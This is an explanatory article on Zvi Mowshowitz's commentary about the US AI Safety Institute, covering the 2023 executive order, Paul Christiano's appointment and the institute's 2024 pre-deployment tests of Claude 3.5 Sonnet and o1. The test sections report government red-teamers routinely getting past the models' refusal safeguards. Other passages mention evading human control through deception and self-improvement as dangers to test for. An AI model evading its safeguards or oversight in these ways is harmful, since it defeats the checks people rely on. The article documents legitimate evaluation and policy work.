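# Zvi Mowshowitz's coverage of the US AI Safety Institute, 2023–2025

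## The founding of the institute and Mowshowitz's first reading, November 2023

The US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) was a federal body that tested advanced AI models and wrote guidance on how to test them. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023 as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The institute never had the power to license a model or stop a company from releasing one, so its value depended on learning useful things and persuading others to act on them.

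Zvi Mowshowitz followed the institute from the start in Don't Worry About the Vase, his newsletter on AI news and policy. He has a background in mathematics, trading and game design and wrote about COVID before he turned to AI, according to Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, in the episode *The AI Safety Debates with Zvi Mowshowitz*. The notes to a later episode, *Pick Your Poison*, credit him with five or more long posts a week. One of these is a numbered roundup of the week's news, in which he quotes dozens of people and answers most of them in a line or two. Most of his remarks on the institute are in these roundups, and some are only a sentence long.

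Mowshowitz expects that a race to build superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) and give it to everyone would leave no humans alive. That is the extreme case of existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. On most other subjects, he favors less regulation. In *AI #36*, his weekly post of 2 November 2023, he concluded that a California bill on algorithmic discrimination would require anyone who used a spreadsheet to make an important decision to give the state a yearly impact assessment. He called it "an absurdly bad bill". So when he reads a government document on AI, he wants the part about frontier models, the most capable of their time, and expects little good from the rest.

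NIST is an odd place for that part, because it measures things and writes technical standards but has no general power to regulate. Companies follow its standards because they find them useful or because another authority has put them in a contract or rule.

The institute's work came from *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Vice President Kamala Harris announced the institute on 1 November in a speech at the US embassy in London, on her way to the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. She wanted to deal with everyday harms such as bias and disinformation as well as threats to humanity, according to The Independent's *Vice president Harris sets out measures to tackle 'full spectrum' of AI risks*. The institute had no regulatory power, but in the same speech Harris warned that without regulation and strong oversight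 some technology companies put profit ahead of their customers' wellbeing, as quoted in Bloomberg News's *Kamala Harris Will Lay Out AI Strategy in London Speech* (2023).

The U.S. Department of Commerce, in *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), said the institute would help write standards for testing models and for making them safe and secure. It would set further standards for authenticating content made by AI, and give researchers somewhere to run tests. It would also support the responsibilities that Biden's executive order had assigned to the department. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *Vice President Harris Announces New US Initiatives on AI Use* (2023), described the institute's job as putting into practice NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI.

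### Sections 4.1 and 4.2 of the order

Mowshowitz spent Halloween reading the whole order, a little under 20,000 words, and wrote it up the next day, the day of Harris's speech. His *On the Executive Order* (2023) goes clause by clause through the two sections that the institute's work came from, but does not mention the institute.

Section 4.1 of the order gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the director of NIST, 270 days to produce guidelines for assessing and managing the safety of "dual-use foundation models". NIST also had to help provide places to test such models and launch an initiative to create guidance and benchmarks for capabilities that could do harm, for instance in cybersecurity and biosecurity. The order defined a dual-use foundation model as a general-purpose model that has at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and performs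 well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its three examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws automatically; and evading human control through deception.

Mowshowitz thought this definition was mostly excellent. His only serious complaint was the minimum parameter count. He could imagine a model with 13 billion parameters becoming dangerous enough before long, and he wondered how many companies would now build models with 19 billion. He called the tasks in section 4.1 very important and liked that they were limited to serious misuse, without the unrelated causes often added to government documents. The section does not mention existential risk, but he took it as implied, which the example about evading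 human control partly supports.

The 270 days ran to 26 July 2024. Mowshowitz complained that the government had given itself that long "to launch an initiative to create guidance to then evaluate something", but judged the delay unfortunate rather than unreasonable. The joke is a little unfair, since the guidelines on managing risk were due on the same day as the initiative.

Section 4.2 gave the Secretary 90 days to require developers of dual-use foundation models to report their training plans, their security measures for the training and the finished model's weights (its learned parameters), and the results of any red-team tests based on NIST's guidance. In a red-team test, people deliberately try to make a model do harm. Reporting was due to begin by late January 2024, about six months before NIST's guidance on testing was due.

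Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report them. Mowshowitz collected other people's calculations to show how large these numbers were. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, took about 3.14 × 10^23 operations, so the general threshold was some 320 times higher. A cluster at the reporting threshold, running at full capacity, would take 10^6 seconds, or about twelve days, to perform 10^26 operations. Lennart Heim, a researcher on the governance of computing power, estimated that such a cluster would need roughly 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips and knew of no public evidence that anyone had one. Mowshowitz concluded that probably no existing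 model would qualify, though GPT-4 might, and that many in the next generation would.

Under the two sections, NIST writes guidance on testing, and developers tell Commerce the results of any tests they run. No official approves the model, and alarming results do not oblige anyone to hold it back. Developers do not have to test at all. The journalist Timothy Lee had read the order as imposing tests on new models, and Mowshowitz corrected him in *AI #37*, the weekly post of 9 November. He argued that "tell me what tests you run" is different from an order to run them, and that a company could comply with an email reading "safety tests? What are safety tests, we are Meta, lol".

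He did think the reports would have some indirect effect. In a companion post on others' reactions to the order, he agreed with critics that a duty to report test results might discourage companies from testing at all. But he also expected some pressure to test, because a company with no tests to report would stand out. Both effects are plausible, and in November 2023 nobody had evidence on which was larger.

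Mowshowitz concluded that the order "mostly demands a lot of reports, almost entirely from within the government". AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, likewise classes it as applying mainly to government rather than the private sector. He was still happy with it as groundwork. He thought the thresholds were well chosen, because lower ones would have looked unreasonable and drawn more resistance, while higher ones would have caught too little. He also saw how the order could disappoint people who shared his fears, since the public might mistake it for real action and it might crowd out something stronger.

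Mowshowitz called the order's definition of artificial intelligence the big mistake. The order took it from an existing statute, which defines AI as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". He asked whether this would exclude a system that generated its own objectives, which would be a dangerous loophole, and whether it would cover an automatic toilet flusher. He had GPT-4 write an alternative and graded it above the government's. The flaw mattered less for the institute than his emphasis suggests, because sections 4.1 and 4.2 rely mostly on the narrower definition he liked and on counts of computing operations.

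"Mostly reports" has held up well as a description of the order's text, but it somewhat understated what would come of it. A year later the U.S. Department of Commerce could list an institute with staff, a consortium of about 280 members, new guidance and software, and a finished test of an unreleased model. That test, however, came from voluntary agreements with companies, not from the order's reporting rule.

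### The ratchet objection

Serious critics of the order accepted that it required little but expected its demands to grow. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and entrepreneur, argued that computing gets cheaper ("today's supercomputer is tomorrow's pocket watch"), so a fixed threshold will in time catch small companies with no compliance staff. He added that governments tend to make reporting requirements heavier over the years. He wanted the government to regulate applications of AI, such as medical products, and leave the underlying models alone. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, raised the concern most relevant to NIST, that agencies could gradually turn voluntary guidelines into a back-door regulatory regime, and would find this easier because Congress was doing nothing. Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes on economics and progress, wrote sarcastically that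 there was of course no precedent for laws that merely call for reports growing into enormous wastes of time.

Mowshowitz conceded more of this than his tone suggests. In the companion post he called the slippery-slope argument usually valid and the correct reason to worry about the order. He himself cited two of the standard examples: the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to write environmental reviews that now delay construction for years, and the institutional review boards that vet research on human subjects. He wished only that the people alarmed about AI regulation would object as strongly to regulation of housing, medicine and everything else, where he would gladly join them.

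He replied to Ng that the pocket-watch argument overlooks improvements in algorithms and data. These mean that 10^26 operations produce a more capable model every year, so a government worried about dangerous models might one day have to lower the threshold. He also argued that the reporting burden was tiny compared with the cost of the computing, because a developer with an obviously safe system could simply write down the size of the run, the data centre and the standard tests. He thought regulating applications could not work for a powerful model whose weights anyone can download, because someone will do whatever the model makes possible. It would also be far more intrusive, since somebody would have to check the commands people give to every general-purpose model, while enforcing a rule about training would only require watching a few very large data centres.

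These are good replies to Ng, but they are weak against Thierer, who predicted that soft guidance would harden into rules. Mowshowitz expected roughly the same thing and hoped for it. In *AI #37* he wrote that the duty to report tests "could and likely will evolve into some form of testing requirement", and in the companion post he said that the ability to interfere with AI capabilities was ultimately the point. "It is only reports" is a fair rebuttal to a critic like James Broughel, who in Forbes accused the government of regulating first and asking questions later. It cannot reassure someone who, like Mowshowitz himself, thinks the reports are the first step. His disagreement with Thierer is over whether future models could be dangerous enough to justify the later steps.

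The same disagreement appeared in an open letter signed by the investor Marc Andreessen, Meta's chief AI scientist Yann LeCun and the economist Tyler Cowen, among others. They objected that the definition of a dual-use foundation model was too broad and would burden small companies and open-source developers. Mowshowitz returned to the order's three examples of weapons, cyberattacks and evasion of human control, and asked which of these the signatories wanted small companies to be free to enable without telling anyone. But he agreed with them about the definition of AI.

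So far, neither the fear nor the hope has come true. On his first day in office in 2025, President Trump rescinded the requirement to submit safety tests and called it overly burdensome, CIO Dive reported. He later signed an order on AI security that revived some of the same ideas. Later rules can build on an earlier one only if it stays in force, and an executive order lasts only as long as the sitting president wants it to.

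### First words on the institute

*AI #36*, published the day after Harris's speech, contains Mowshowitz's first mention of the US institute. It is a single sentence at the top of a list of new things, which also includes a forecasting model and a book by Cowen. He wrote that Commerce would establish the institute to lead the government's work on AI safety and trust, particularly for evaluating the most advanced models. Most of the sentence comes almost word for word from the department's press release, and he added no opinion. In the same post, he included a long quotation about a new safety team at OpenAI and called the team "unadulterated good news". A week later, in *AI #37*, he discussed federal policy in terms of the executive order.

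Mowshowitz wrote of the summit's results, "These are modest wins, but they are wins indeed." The European Union and 28 countries, including China, had signed a declaration that AI poses significant risks, the largest AI companies had published safety policies, and South Korea and France had agreed to host further summits. He was disappointed that the declaration went only as far as "catastrophic" harm, and that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, who had spoken plainly about extinction before, avoided the subject in his closing speech.

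This account mentions the US institute only in passing. Heim had counted the American and British institutes, which were to work as partners, among the summit's achievements, as seeds of new international institutions. Mowshowitz replied that cooperation between those two countries was "the lowest of low-hanging fruit" and that nothing would last without China. He was warmer about the British side, and thought the Frontier AI Taskforce, which became the UK's AI Safety Institute that month, was recruiting very strong people despite government salaries and rules.

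Mowshowitz doubted that the US government could recruit AI experts as the British taskforce had, given what he had heard about federal hiring and pay. The executive order called for a surge of such experts into federal service, and in *On the Executive Order* he commented, "Good luck, everyone involved". He wrote that the taskforce attracted talent because of its mission, and that the United States had no good way to duplicate that. On the day he wrote this, Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute, which had much the same mission as the taskforce.

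## Elizabeth Kelly, Paul Christiano and the reported staff revolt, February–April 2024

The institute's first two leaders already worked for the government, so their appointments did not test Mowshowitz's doubts about recruitment. On 7 February 2024 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly as director, a post she held until 2025, and Elham Tabassi as chief technology officer. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Kelly came from the White House National Economic Council, where she had worked mainly on financial regulation and technology policy. She had played a large part in drafting the executive order, according to AP's *Biden Administration Names Director Of New AI Safety Institute* (2024).

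Kelly's job was to manage the institute and coordinate its work with NIST, the rest of Commerce and other agencies, while Tabassi led the main technical programmes, as the law firm Akin Gump explained in *Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Leadership at U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024). In NIST's announcement (2024), Tabassi, already the agency's chief AI adviser, looked forward to "science-based, and empirically backed guidelines and standards", language typical of NIST. In VentureBeat's *Biden appoints AI Safety Institute leaders as NIST funding concerns linger*, the AI ethics researcher Rumman Chowdhury, who did not know Kelly, called Tabassi one of the most level-headed people she knew.

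Mowshowitz passed over both women when he assessed the leadership team in April. He had written about their agency, NIST, in *AI #54*, his weekly post of 7 March. He argued that somebody has to set and enforce standards for AI and that people usually suggest NIST, but that it works under "terrible conditions". He quoted at length from a Washington Post investigation, which reported that black mould had driven some employees out of their offices, researchers slept in their laboratories to protect experiments during blackouts, and staff carried hard drives between buildings because the internet connection could not handle large files. More than 60 per cent of the agency's facilities fell short of federal standards. "If we are going to take this seriously, we need to take this seriously," Mowshowitz concluded. His complaint was about resources, and he did not ask whether an agency used to measuring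 well-understood things was the right place to test for dangers nobody had yet seen.

### The VentureBeat report

In early March 2024, the technology news site VentureBeat reported that NIST staff members and scientists had threatened to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano to a crucial position at the institute. The same day, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer announced up to $10 million for the institute.

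Christiano is a computer scientist who used to run OpenAI's language model alignment team, which worked on getting models to do what people want. There he pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers train the first model to give answers the second rates highly. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that does theoretical research on alignment. He also started a project to test other companies' frontier models for dangerous capabilities, which later became a separate organisation, Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR). In these tests, researchers give a model tasks that it would be alarming for it to complete and see how far it gets.

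According to VentureBeat, NIST employees feared that Christiano's links to effective altruism and longtermism could compromise the institute's objectivity and integrity. Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to use evidence and reason to work out how to benefit others as much as possible. Longtermism, an offshoot, gives priority to humanity's long-term future, so many longtermists care a great deal about existential risk. Filan (2021) introduced Christiano in an interview as a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that studied such risks. The appointment allegedly came directly from Raimondo, and one source claimed that officials had rushed Christiano through hiring without anyone knowing until that day.

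All of this came from "at least two sources with direct knowledge of the situation", who asked for anonymity. VentureBeat did not say that they worked at NIST, though NIST employees might well have asked the reporter not to name their employer. It did not say how many people were threatening to resign, and it cited no letter or other document. The sources were right about the appointment, which Commerce did not announce until the following month, so they probably had some inside knowledge. That does not show that they knew how many employees would really quit over it.

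The evidence for a staff revolt was no stronger by mid-April. Ars Technica still wrote of "rumors" that staff opposed Christiano's hiring, and it relied on VentureBeat's two anonymous sources for the threats to resign. Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute* reproduces the Ars Technica article at length. Neither Ars Technica nor VentureBeat named anyone who had resigned.

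VentureBeat also seems to have revised its story after publication. The opening called the position "crucial" when Mowshowitz quoted it a week later, but now calls it "crucial, though non-political". Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists had complained on X that the story left out what kind of position it was and how well Christiano's experience fitted the work. The current version covers both and quotes one of Kaushik's posts. These changes make the story fairer to Christiano but add no further evidence of a revolt.

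### Mowshowitz's defence

In *AI #55*, the weekly post of 14 March, Mowshowitz called Christiano an "excellent choice" and doubted that anything was happening inside NIST, "let alone a crisis". He thought the article was an attempt to create the crisis it described, and the product of a "rather vile systematic, deliberate smear campaign". One commentator he quoted concluded that two activists, out of 3,500 employees, were behind it, both from the camp that cares about AI's effects on disadvantaged groups. Mowshowitz was not convinced, because the sources could equally have been accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster, or one person from each side.

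Mowshowitz was right to distrust VentureBeat's sourcing, but he had even less evidence for a smear campaign. VentureBeat had at least talked to two people. Mowshowitz did not know who they were or what they wanted, and his confidence that somebody had organised a campaign is hard to reconcile with his uncertainty about which faction they belonged to. The site's earlier stories about a "widening web" of effective altruists in AI security show a sustained interest in the subject but do not show bad faith.

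If the story was true and scientists were rebelling because the government had bypassed its normal hiring procedures, Mowshowitz wrote, "good riddance". He had talked to people who had tried to hire competent staff through those procedures, and said the executive order contained provisions to get around the normal process because it "make[s] sane hiring impossible". Kaushik agreed in milder terms that a quick hire was something to celebrate, since the order's deadlines required it. Mowshowitz also said good riddance to anyone who objected to taking existential risk seriously at all, though he guessed few such people were involved.

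This was much harsher than Kaushik's position. Kaushik told VentureBeat that it would be a shame if appointments drove out NIST's "superstar scientists", and that he hoped Raimondo would then weigh what she was losing against the one person she was gaining. Kaushik has the better argument here. A week earlier, Mowshowitz had praised what NIST's people had achieved in crumbling buildings, and in November he had doubted that the government could attract talent. Losing experienced scientists, even ones who are wrong about Christiano, would hurt an agency in that position.

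Loyalty to effective altruism does not explain Mowshowitz's defence of Christiano. In the same post, he mocked the Centre for Effective Altruism for a job advertisement that treated the movement's scandals as a communications problem. He also accepted that appointing some people would be a worry because they would be at the institute "purely to be an EA voice", but he thought that anyone who put Christiano in that group did not know Christiano's work.

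Mowshowitz and Christiano did not agree on everything. In 80,000 Hours' *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*, an interview from that spring, the host Rob Wiblin said Christiano would welcome a general slowdown in AI but was unsure that slowing it a little in particular places would achieve much. Christiano, whom critics called a "doomer", was thus less keen on slowing individual companies than many people who share his fears. Mowshowitz made the best case he could for going faster, but said he did not believe one claim it might rest on, that the time taken to build human-level AI hardly affects whether it is safe. He said he would be "really happy" if everyone decided to pause.

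### Neutral science

The best argument against the appointment is that it could damage NIST's reputation for careful measurement without an agenda, which NIST depends on because its AI guidance is voluntary. That argument applies even if nobody at NIST threatened to resign. The economist Eli Dourado, whom Mowshowitz quoted, wrote that NIST was known as a non-ideological agency and that "for better or for worse, this appointment undermines that". Kaushik thought Christiano "extremely qualified" but understood why NIST's scientists might be apprehensive. He told VentureBeat that their work had always been "highly grounded", whereas a programme to evaluate hypothetical risks from general-purpose models was "uncharted territory".

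Christiano's public forecasts made this worse. On the podcast Bankless in 2023, he had estimated a 10 to 20 per cent chance of an AI takeover in which humans die, and perhaps a 50-50 chance of "doom" overall soon after AI reaches human level. According to the Ars Technica article on Slashdot, some people feared that hiring him would encourage "non-scientific thinking" at NIST. His figures are personal judgements that nobody can check by repeating a measurement. A scientist who has spent a career reducing measurement uncertainty could reasonably be uneasy about a new head of AI safety who publicly offers such numbers.

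Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, objected to NIST's assignment, complaining that the government had told the agency to worry about fantasy scenarios. If she is right, a different appointee would not have solved the problem. Critics of the focus on existential risk also say it draws attention away from harms that are already measurable, such as bias and misinformation.

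The allegation of a rushed hiring also followed an earlier complaint about NIST's handling of the institute. In December 2023, members of the House Science Committee from both parties wrote to NIST to criticise its lack of transparency and its failure to announce a competition for research grants connected with the institute. The dispute centred on a possible grant to the RAND Corporation, a think tank with its own ties to effective altruism. People who had followed that dispute were bound to find a hurried appointment of someone with similar ties suspicious.

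Mowshowitz replied to Dourado that claims like his were what damaged NIST's reputation. He saw nothing ideological about Christiano, unless caring about existential risk is ideological "in the department tasked with preventing existential risk". He added that rejecting such a qualified person for his views would be even more ideological, given that people with other ideologies hold so many similar posts.

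The first part of this reply largely concedes Dourado's point, which was about how NIST would look. An agency can lose its reputation for neutrality through unfair accusations as well as fair ones. The second part overstates the institute's job, because section 4.1 of the executive order is about testing for particular dangerous capabilities and at most implies existential risk.

That narrower job is the better defence of Christiano. Testers who want to know whether a model can guide a novice through a difficult step in making a pathogen can run the same experiment and get the same result whether they think the chance of doom is 50 per cent or zero. Their beliefs matter more when they decide which dangers to test for and how well a model must perform to warrant concern. The critics' concern about Christiano's views is legitimate for those decisions. But someone at the institute had to make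 them, and a person who had never tested a frontier model would have had less knowledge to base them on.

Few people had done more of this work than Christiano. Haydn Belfield, an AI policy researcher, called him a key figure in AI evaluations and noted that he already sat on the advisory board of the UK AISI. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI said that Christiano was in a league of his own for talent and dedication, and called his opponents "thoughtless and reckless". Achiam's praise carries somewhat less weight because he worked for Christiano's former employer, whose models the institute would want to test. Kaushik called Christiano extremely qualified for work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but Christiano's expertise was in testing AI systems, and he would need colleagues who knew about the weapons.

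### The April appointments

In mid-April Raimondo made Christiano head of AI safety. He was to design and run tests of frontier models, focusing on capabilities relevant to national security, and to contribute guidance on testing and reducing risks, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. In March, Kaushik had suggested that VentureBeat was leading readers to assume Christiano would have a leadership role. That assumption was correct, since Commerce now listed him as a member of the institute's executive leadership team.

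Raimondo announced four other appointments with Christiano's. Mara Quintero Campbell, who had managed operations for 300 staff at Commerce's Economic Development Administration, became acting chief operating officer and chief of staff. Adam Russell, an anthropologist who had run research programmes for the military and intelligence agencies, became chief vision officer, responsible for shaping the institute's strategy and explaining it to outsiders. Rob Reich, a political scientist on leave from Stanford, joined as senior adviser to work with civil society groups. Mark Latonero, previously deputy director of the White House's National AI Initiative Office, became head of international engagement.

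In *AI #60*, the weekly post of 18 April, Mowshowitz noted that Christiano "was indeed appointed". He added that at a meeting that week, someone who very much wanted Christiano to get the job had asserted that half the staff were threatening to walk out over it. Mowshowitz thought this probably showed how effective journalism can be when it is based on "find two people who are mad". VentureBeat had never claimed anything like half the staff, so the anecdote is good evidence that the story had grown as people repeated it. Mowshowitz's own version errs in the other direction, because two sources may be describing the anger of many colleagues or only their own, and VentureBeat's readers could not tell which.

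Mowshowitz called the new leadership "a well-balanced team". He understood that Campbell was there to get things done, and he placed Reich and Latonero at the "ethical end of the concern spectrum", meaning that they worried more about issues like fairness and rights than about extinction. Their appointments partly counter the fear that effective altruists were taking over the institute. But Reich and Latonero handled relations with civil society and other governments, while Christiano was in charge of the tests, including those his team would run on unreleased models later that year.

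## The testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, August 2024

On 29 August 2024, four months after Christiano's appointment, the institute announced voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, each in the form of a memorandum of understanding. Each company would give the institute access to its major new models before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Each would also work with the institute on ways to measure models' capabilities and risks, and to reduce those risks. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies, in close collaboration with the UK AISI.

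NIST did not announce any requirement that the companies wait for test results before releasing a model or that anyone publish the results, and it did not announce any power for the institute to block a release. It also did not define a "major" model or specify how long before release the testers would get access to one.

A week later, Mowshowitz called the agreements the best news of the previous week. He thought they should have pleased everyone, because two companies were setting a good example, the government would learn more about new models, and no one else faced new restrictions. He also wrote that everyone would get an alert if the testers found something worrying, but NIST had promised only to give feedback to the companies. He set up prediction markets on whether Google, Meta and xAI would follow.

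Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that it was important for such testing to happen "at the national level". Mowshowitz read this as a dig at SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow safety plans. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) also linked the timing of the agreements to the push for such laws. Mowshowitz replied that the agreement was great, but "call me back when this is codified or all major players are in". He added that if the bill had made OpenAI sign sooner, it had already done some good. California's governor vetoed the bill a month later.

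Mowshowitz spent more of that post on the replies to Altman than on the agreements. Some people thought the government had taken control of OpenAI, and others thought OpenAI was using the government to shut out competitors. He concluded that no action on AI safety, however small, would satisfy this crowd. Angry Twitter replies are a poor sample of the opposition, which he partly acknowledged by adding that Twitter is not real life. Two of the replies also raised real problems. One person asked what OpenAI would do if the government told it not to release a model, which Mowshowitz agreed was a good question. Another wanted the institute to publish its evaluations so everyone could learn from them.

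Writing about the Bletchley summit in 2023, Mowshowitz had called evaluations a key component of any realistic strategy, but not a complete strategy. He had also warned against relying on them without considering AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. The first tests under the agreements included agents.

### The test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The institute and the UK AISI began by testing an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic received the findings before it released the model on 22 October 2024, and it disclosed the joint test in its *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum*. NIST published the findings four weeks after the release in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. The two institutes had never before shared results from parallel tests of an unreleased model, according to MLex's *US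 and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024).

The technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describes separate tests in four areas: biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and the safeguards meant to make the model refuse harmful requests. The institutes compared the new model with three already public, the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview.

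In some tests the model only answered questions, while in others it worked as an agent. For the agent tests, the testers' software sent the model a description of the task and a list of tools, and the model reasoned about the problem and proposed a command. The software ran the command in an isolated virtual environment and added the result to the next prompt. This continued until the model finished or ran out of steps. Staff first tried the setup on a practice set of tasks so they could fix faults that might limit the model's performance.

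The table gives the main scores and those for OpenAI's o1, which the institutes tested next. Each "best other" score is from the comparison model that did best on that test.

| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best other | o1 | Best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public cyber challenges solved | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: "apprentice" cyber challenges solved | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
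| US: improving machine-learning models (100% = best human result) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering tasks | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning tasks | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Many of these gaps are tiny. In the cyber tests, Claude had ten attempts at each challenge, and one success counted as solving it. On the American set, 32.5 per cent is 13 challenges and 35 per cent is 14. The British set had 14 challenges at apprentice level (one to three years in the profession), of which the new Claude solved five and the earlier version four. The standard error on the American score is about seven percentage points, and the institutes warned that small differences might fall within the margin of error. The results are better evidence of roughly what such models could do in late 2024 than of differences between them. The new Claude solved 90 per cent of the challenges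 for technical people with no security training, and no model solved any of the three hardest.

The US institute tested Claude on biology with five sets of multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public benchmark of practical research tasks. Claude did much worse than human experts on planning DNA cloning, troubleshooting laboratory protocols and reading scientific figures. It matched them on reading tables. It slightly outperformed them on questions about DNA and protein sequences, but only when it could use software for analysing sequences. The UK AISI did not publish its biology results.

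Both institutes got past the safeguards they tested, the American one in most cases and the British one routinely. NIST said this matched earlier research on other models, and that a company can have further protections outside the model. The Center for AI Policy, a campaign group, argued in *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* that the biology and safeguard results raised alarming questions and showed why the institute's work mattered. The safeguard result supports this better than the biology result. The American biology test used multiple-choice questions about ordinary research skills, not knowledge of weapons, and choosing the right answer is much easier than getting an experiment to work.

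US AISI and UK AISI told readers not to treat the results as a sign that the model was safe or suitable for release. The model could probably do more than it did in the tests. The institutes had access for a limited time, and they expected users to find further ways to improve its performance and get past its safeguards. They also spent far less on each task than paying a human to do it would have cost, so a determined user could afford many more attempts.

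### The test of o1

OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024, and NIST published the joint results on 18 December in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. The tests covered three areas this time and left out safeguards. Specialists from the National Security Agency and other federal bodies helped the US institute, which shows one advantage of testing inside government. o1 performed about as well as the other models tested, except in cryptography. In the US set of cyber challenges, it solved every one that any other model solved, plus three cryptography challenges that no other model solved.

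The version of o1 that the institutes tested had trouble using tools and formatting its output. The testers worked around this, but NIST warned that a version better suited to using tools might score higher. NIST made no claims about other versions.

Mowshowitz had raised this problem a few days earlier in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*. After OpenAI published a safety report with the model, one of its employees admitted that some of the tests in it used an earlier, weaker version. In the report, OpenAI wrote only that the two institutes had tested "a version of the o1 model". Mowshowitz hoped they had both had "a full crack at the released version", which he thought would be very good if true and very bad if not. NIST's summary did not make clear whether they had.

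His larger complaint was that a low score might reflect fixable problems in testing rather than a lack of ability. METR, the testing organisation that grew out of Christiano's project, had also examined o1 and judged that about 70 per cent of the failures it saw were probably spurious, including failures to use the tools correctly. Mowshowitz expected o1 to do much better once someone fixed such problems. He worried that a company could release a future model with dangerous abilities that testers had missed for the same reason. OpenAI conceded that its own evaluations gave a lower bound on risk, and he replied that anyone deciding whether a model is safe needs an upper bound.

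This is the best point he made about testing in 2024, and it applies to the institutes as well as to OpenAI. When a model fails a task, the testers learn that they could not get it to succeed in the time they had. Someone else might succeed next month with better software. Testers can't set a strict upper bound on what a model can do, because nobody can try every way of using it, but they can better estimate how close it is to succeeding. The UK AISI did some of this with Claude. When Claude failed certain cyber challenges, the institute's staff gave it hints or corrected its course to find out how little help it needed.

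Both models are now mainly of historical interest. The *o1* page in the research group Epoch AI's model database ranks o1 first of 86 at its release and 124th of 248 since then, with the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 157th.

### The National Security Memorandum

In October 2024, between the agreements and the first published results, the White House issued a National Security Memorandum on AI. It made the institute the government's main point of contact with AI companies for voluntary testing before and after release. The institute would cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and models acting on their own, and the Department of Energy would handle nuclear risks. Other agencies would develop classified tests.

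The White House gave the institute 180 days to test at least two frontier models before their release, "subject to private sector cooperation". The testers were to check whether models could help with attacks and weapons, or automate the development of other dangerous models. By the same deadline, the institute had to give developers guidance on testing and managing risks, and recommend benchmarks for abilities such as science, mathematics and coding. It would also report to the president every year.

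Mowshowitz went through the memorandum clause by clause in *AI #88*, his weekly post at the end of October. He was pleased that self-improvement was on the list of things to test for. He thought it "really dumb" to leave nuclear risks to another department, and wanted the guidance to cover more of the catastrophic and existential threats. He found the target of two models odd because nobody knew which companies would have something worth testing in the next 180 days. He thought the aim should be to test the models that mattered, "not to rack up points".

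His main objection was that companies could refuse. "What do they plan to do when Meta says no?" he asked. The memorandum contains no answer, and its phrase about private sector cooperation means the institute need not meet its target if companies refuse. Mowshowitz concluded that the document was mostly "a nothingburger", although it made clear who would do the government's evaluations. That clarity mattered more than he acknowledged, because the institute depended on companies knowing whom to contact and on other agencies accepting its role. The election was days away, and Mowshowitz expected Kamala Harris to keep most of the memorandum if she won, and Donald Trump to keep much less.

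### The argument over voluntary testing

The government gained a lot from voluntary testing and gave up very little. Within four months of signing, its staff had tested two unreleased frontier models and learned which of their testing methods worked, without needing a new law. Companies get expert criticism in return. Anthropic later wrote in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that government testers had found a range of vulnerabilities in its defences, before and after release, and that the findings had helped it strengthen them. Anthropic has an interest in praising the partnership, but it was also admitting to weaknesses. It might have shown less to testers who could punish it.

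The argument against the agreements is that a company can stop cooperating as soon as cooperation becomes burdensome. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI already had a poor record on voluntary promises. Earlier in August, in *AI #77*, he noted that it had released GPT-4o on 13 May and the accompanying safety report on 8 August, which he considered close to an admission that it had broken its commitments to the White House.

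A company can also keep to an agreement and still give testers very little access. In June 2024 the UK AISI had tested the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and shared its results with the US institute. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* argued that the British testers seemed to have had only shallow access. Its evidence was thin, because it relied on what Anthropic had left out of its report. But the worry is reasonable, since testers with limited access can miss dangerous abilities that users, who have much more time, later find.

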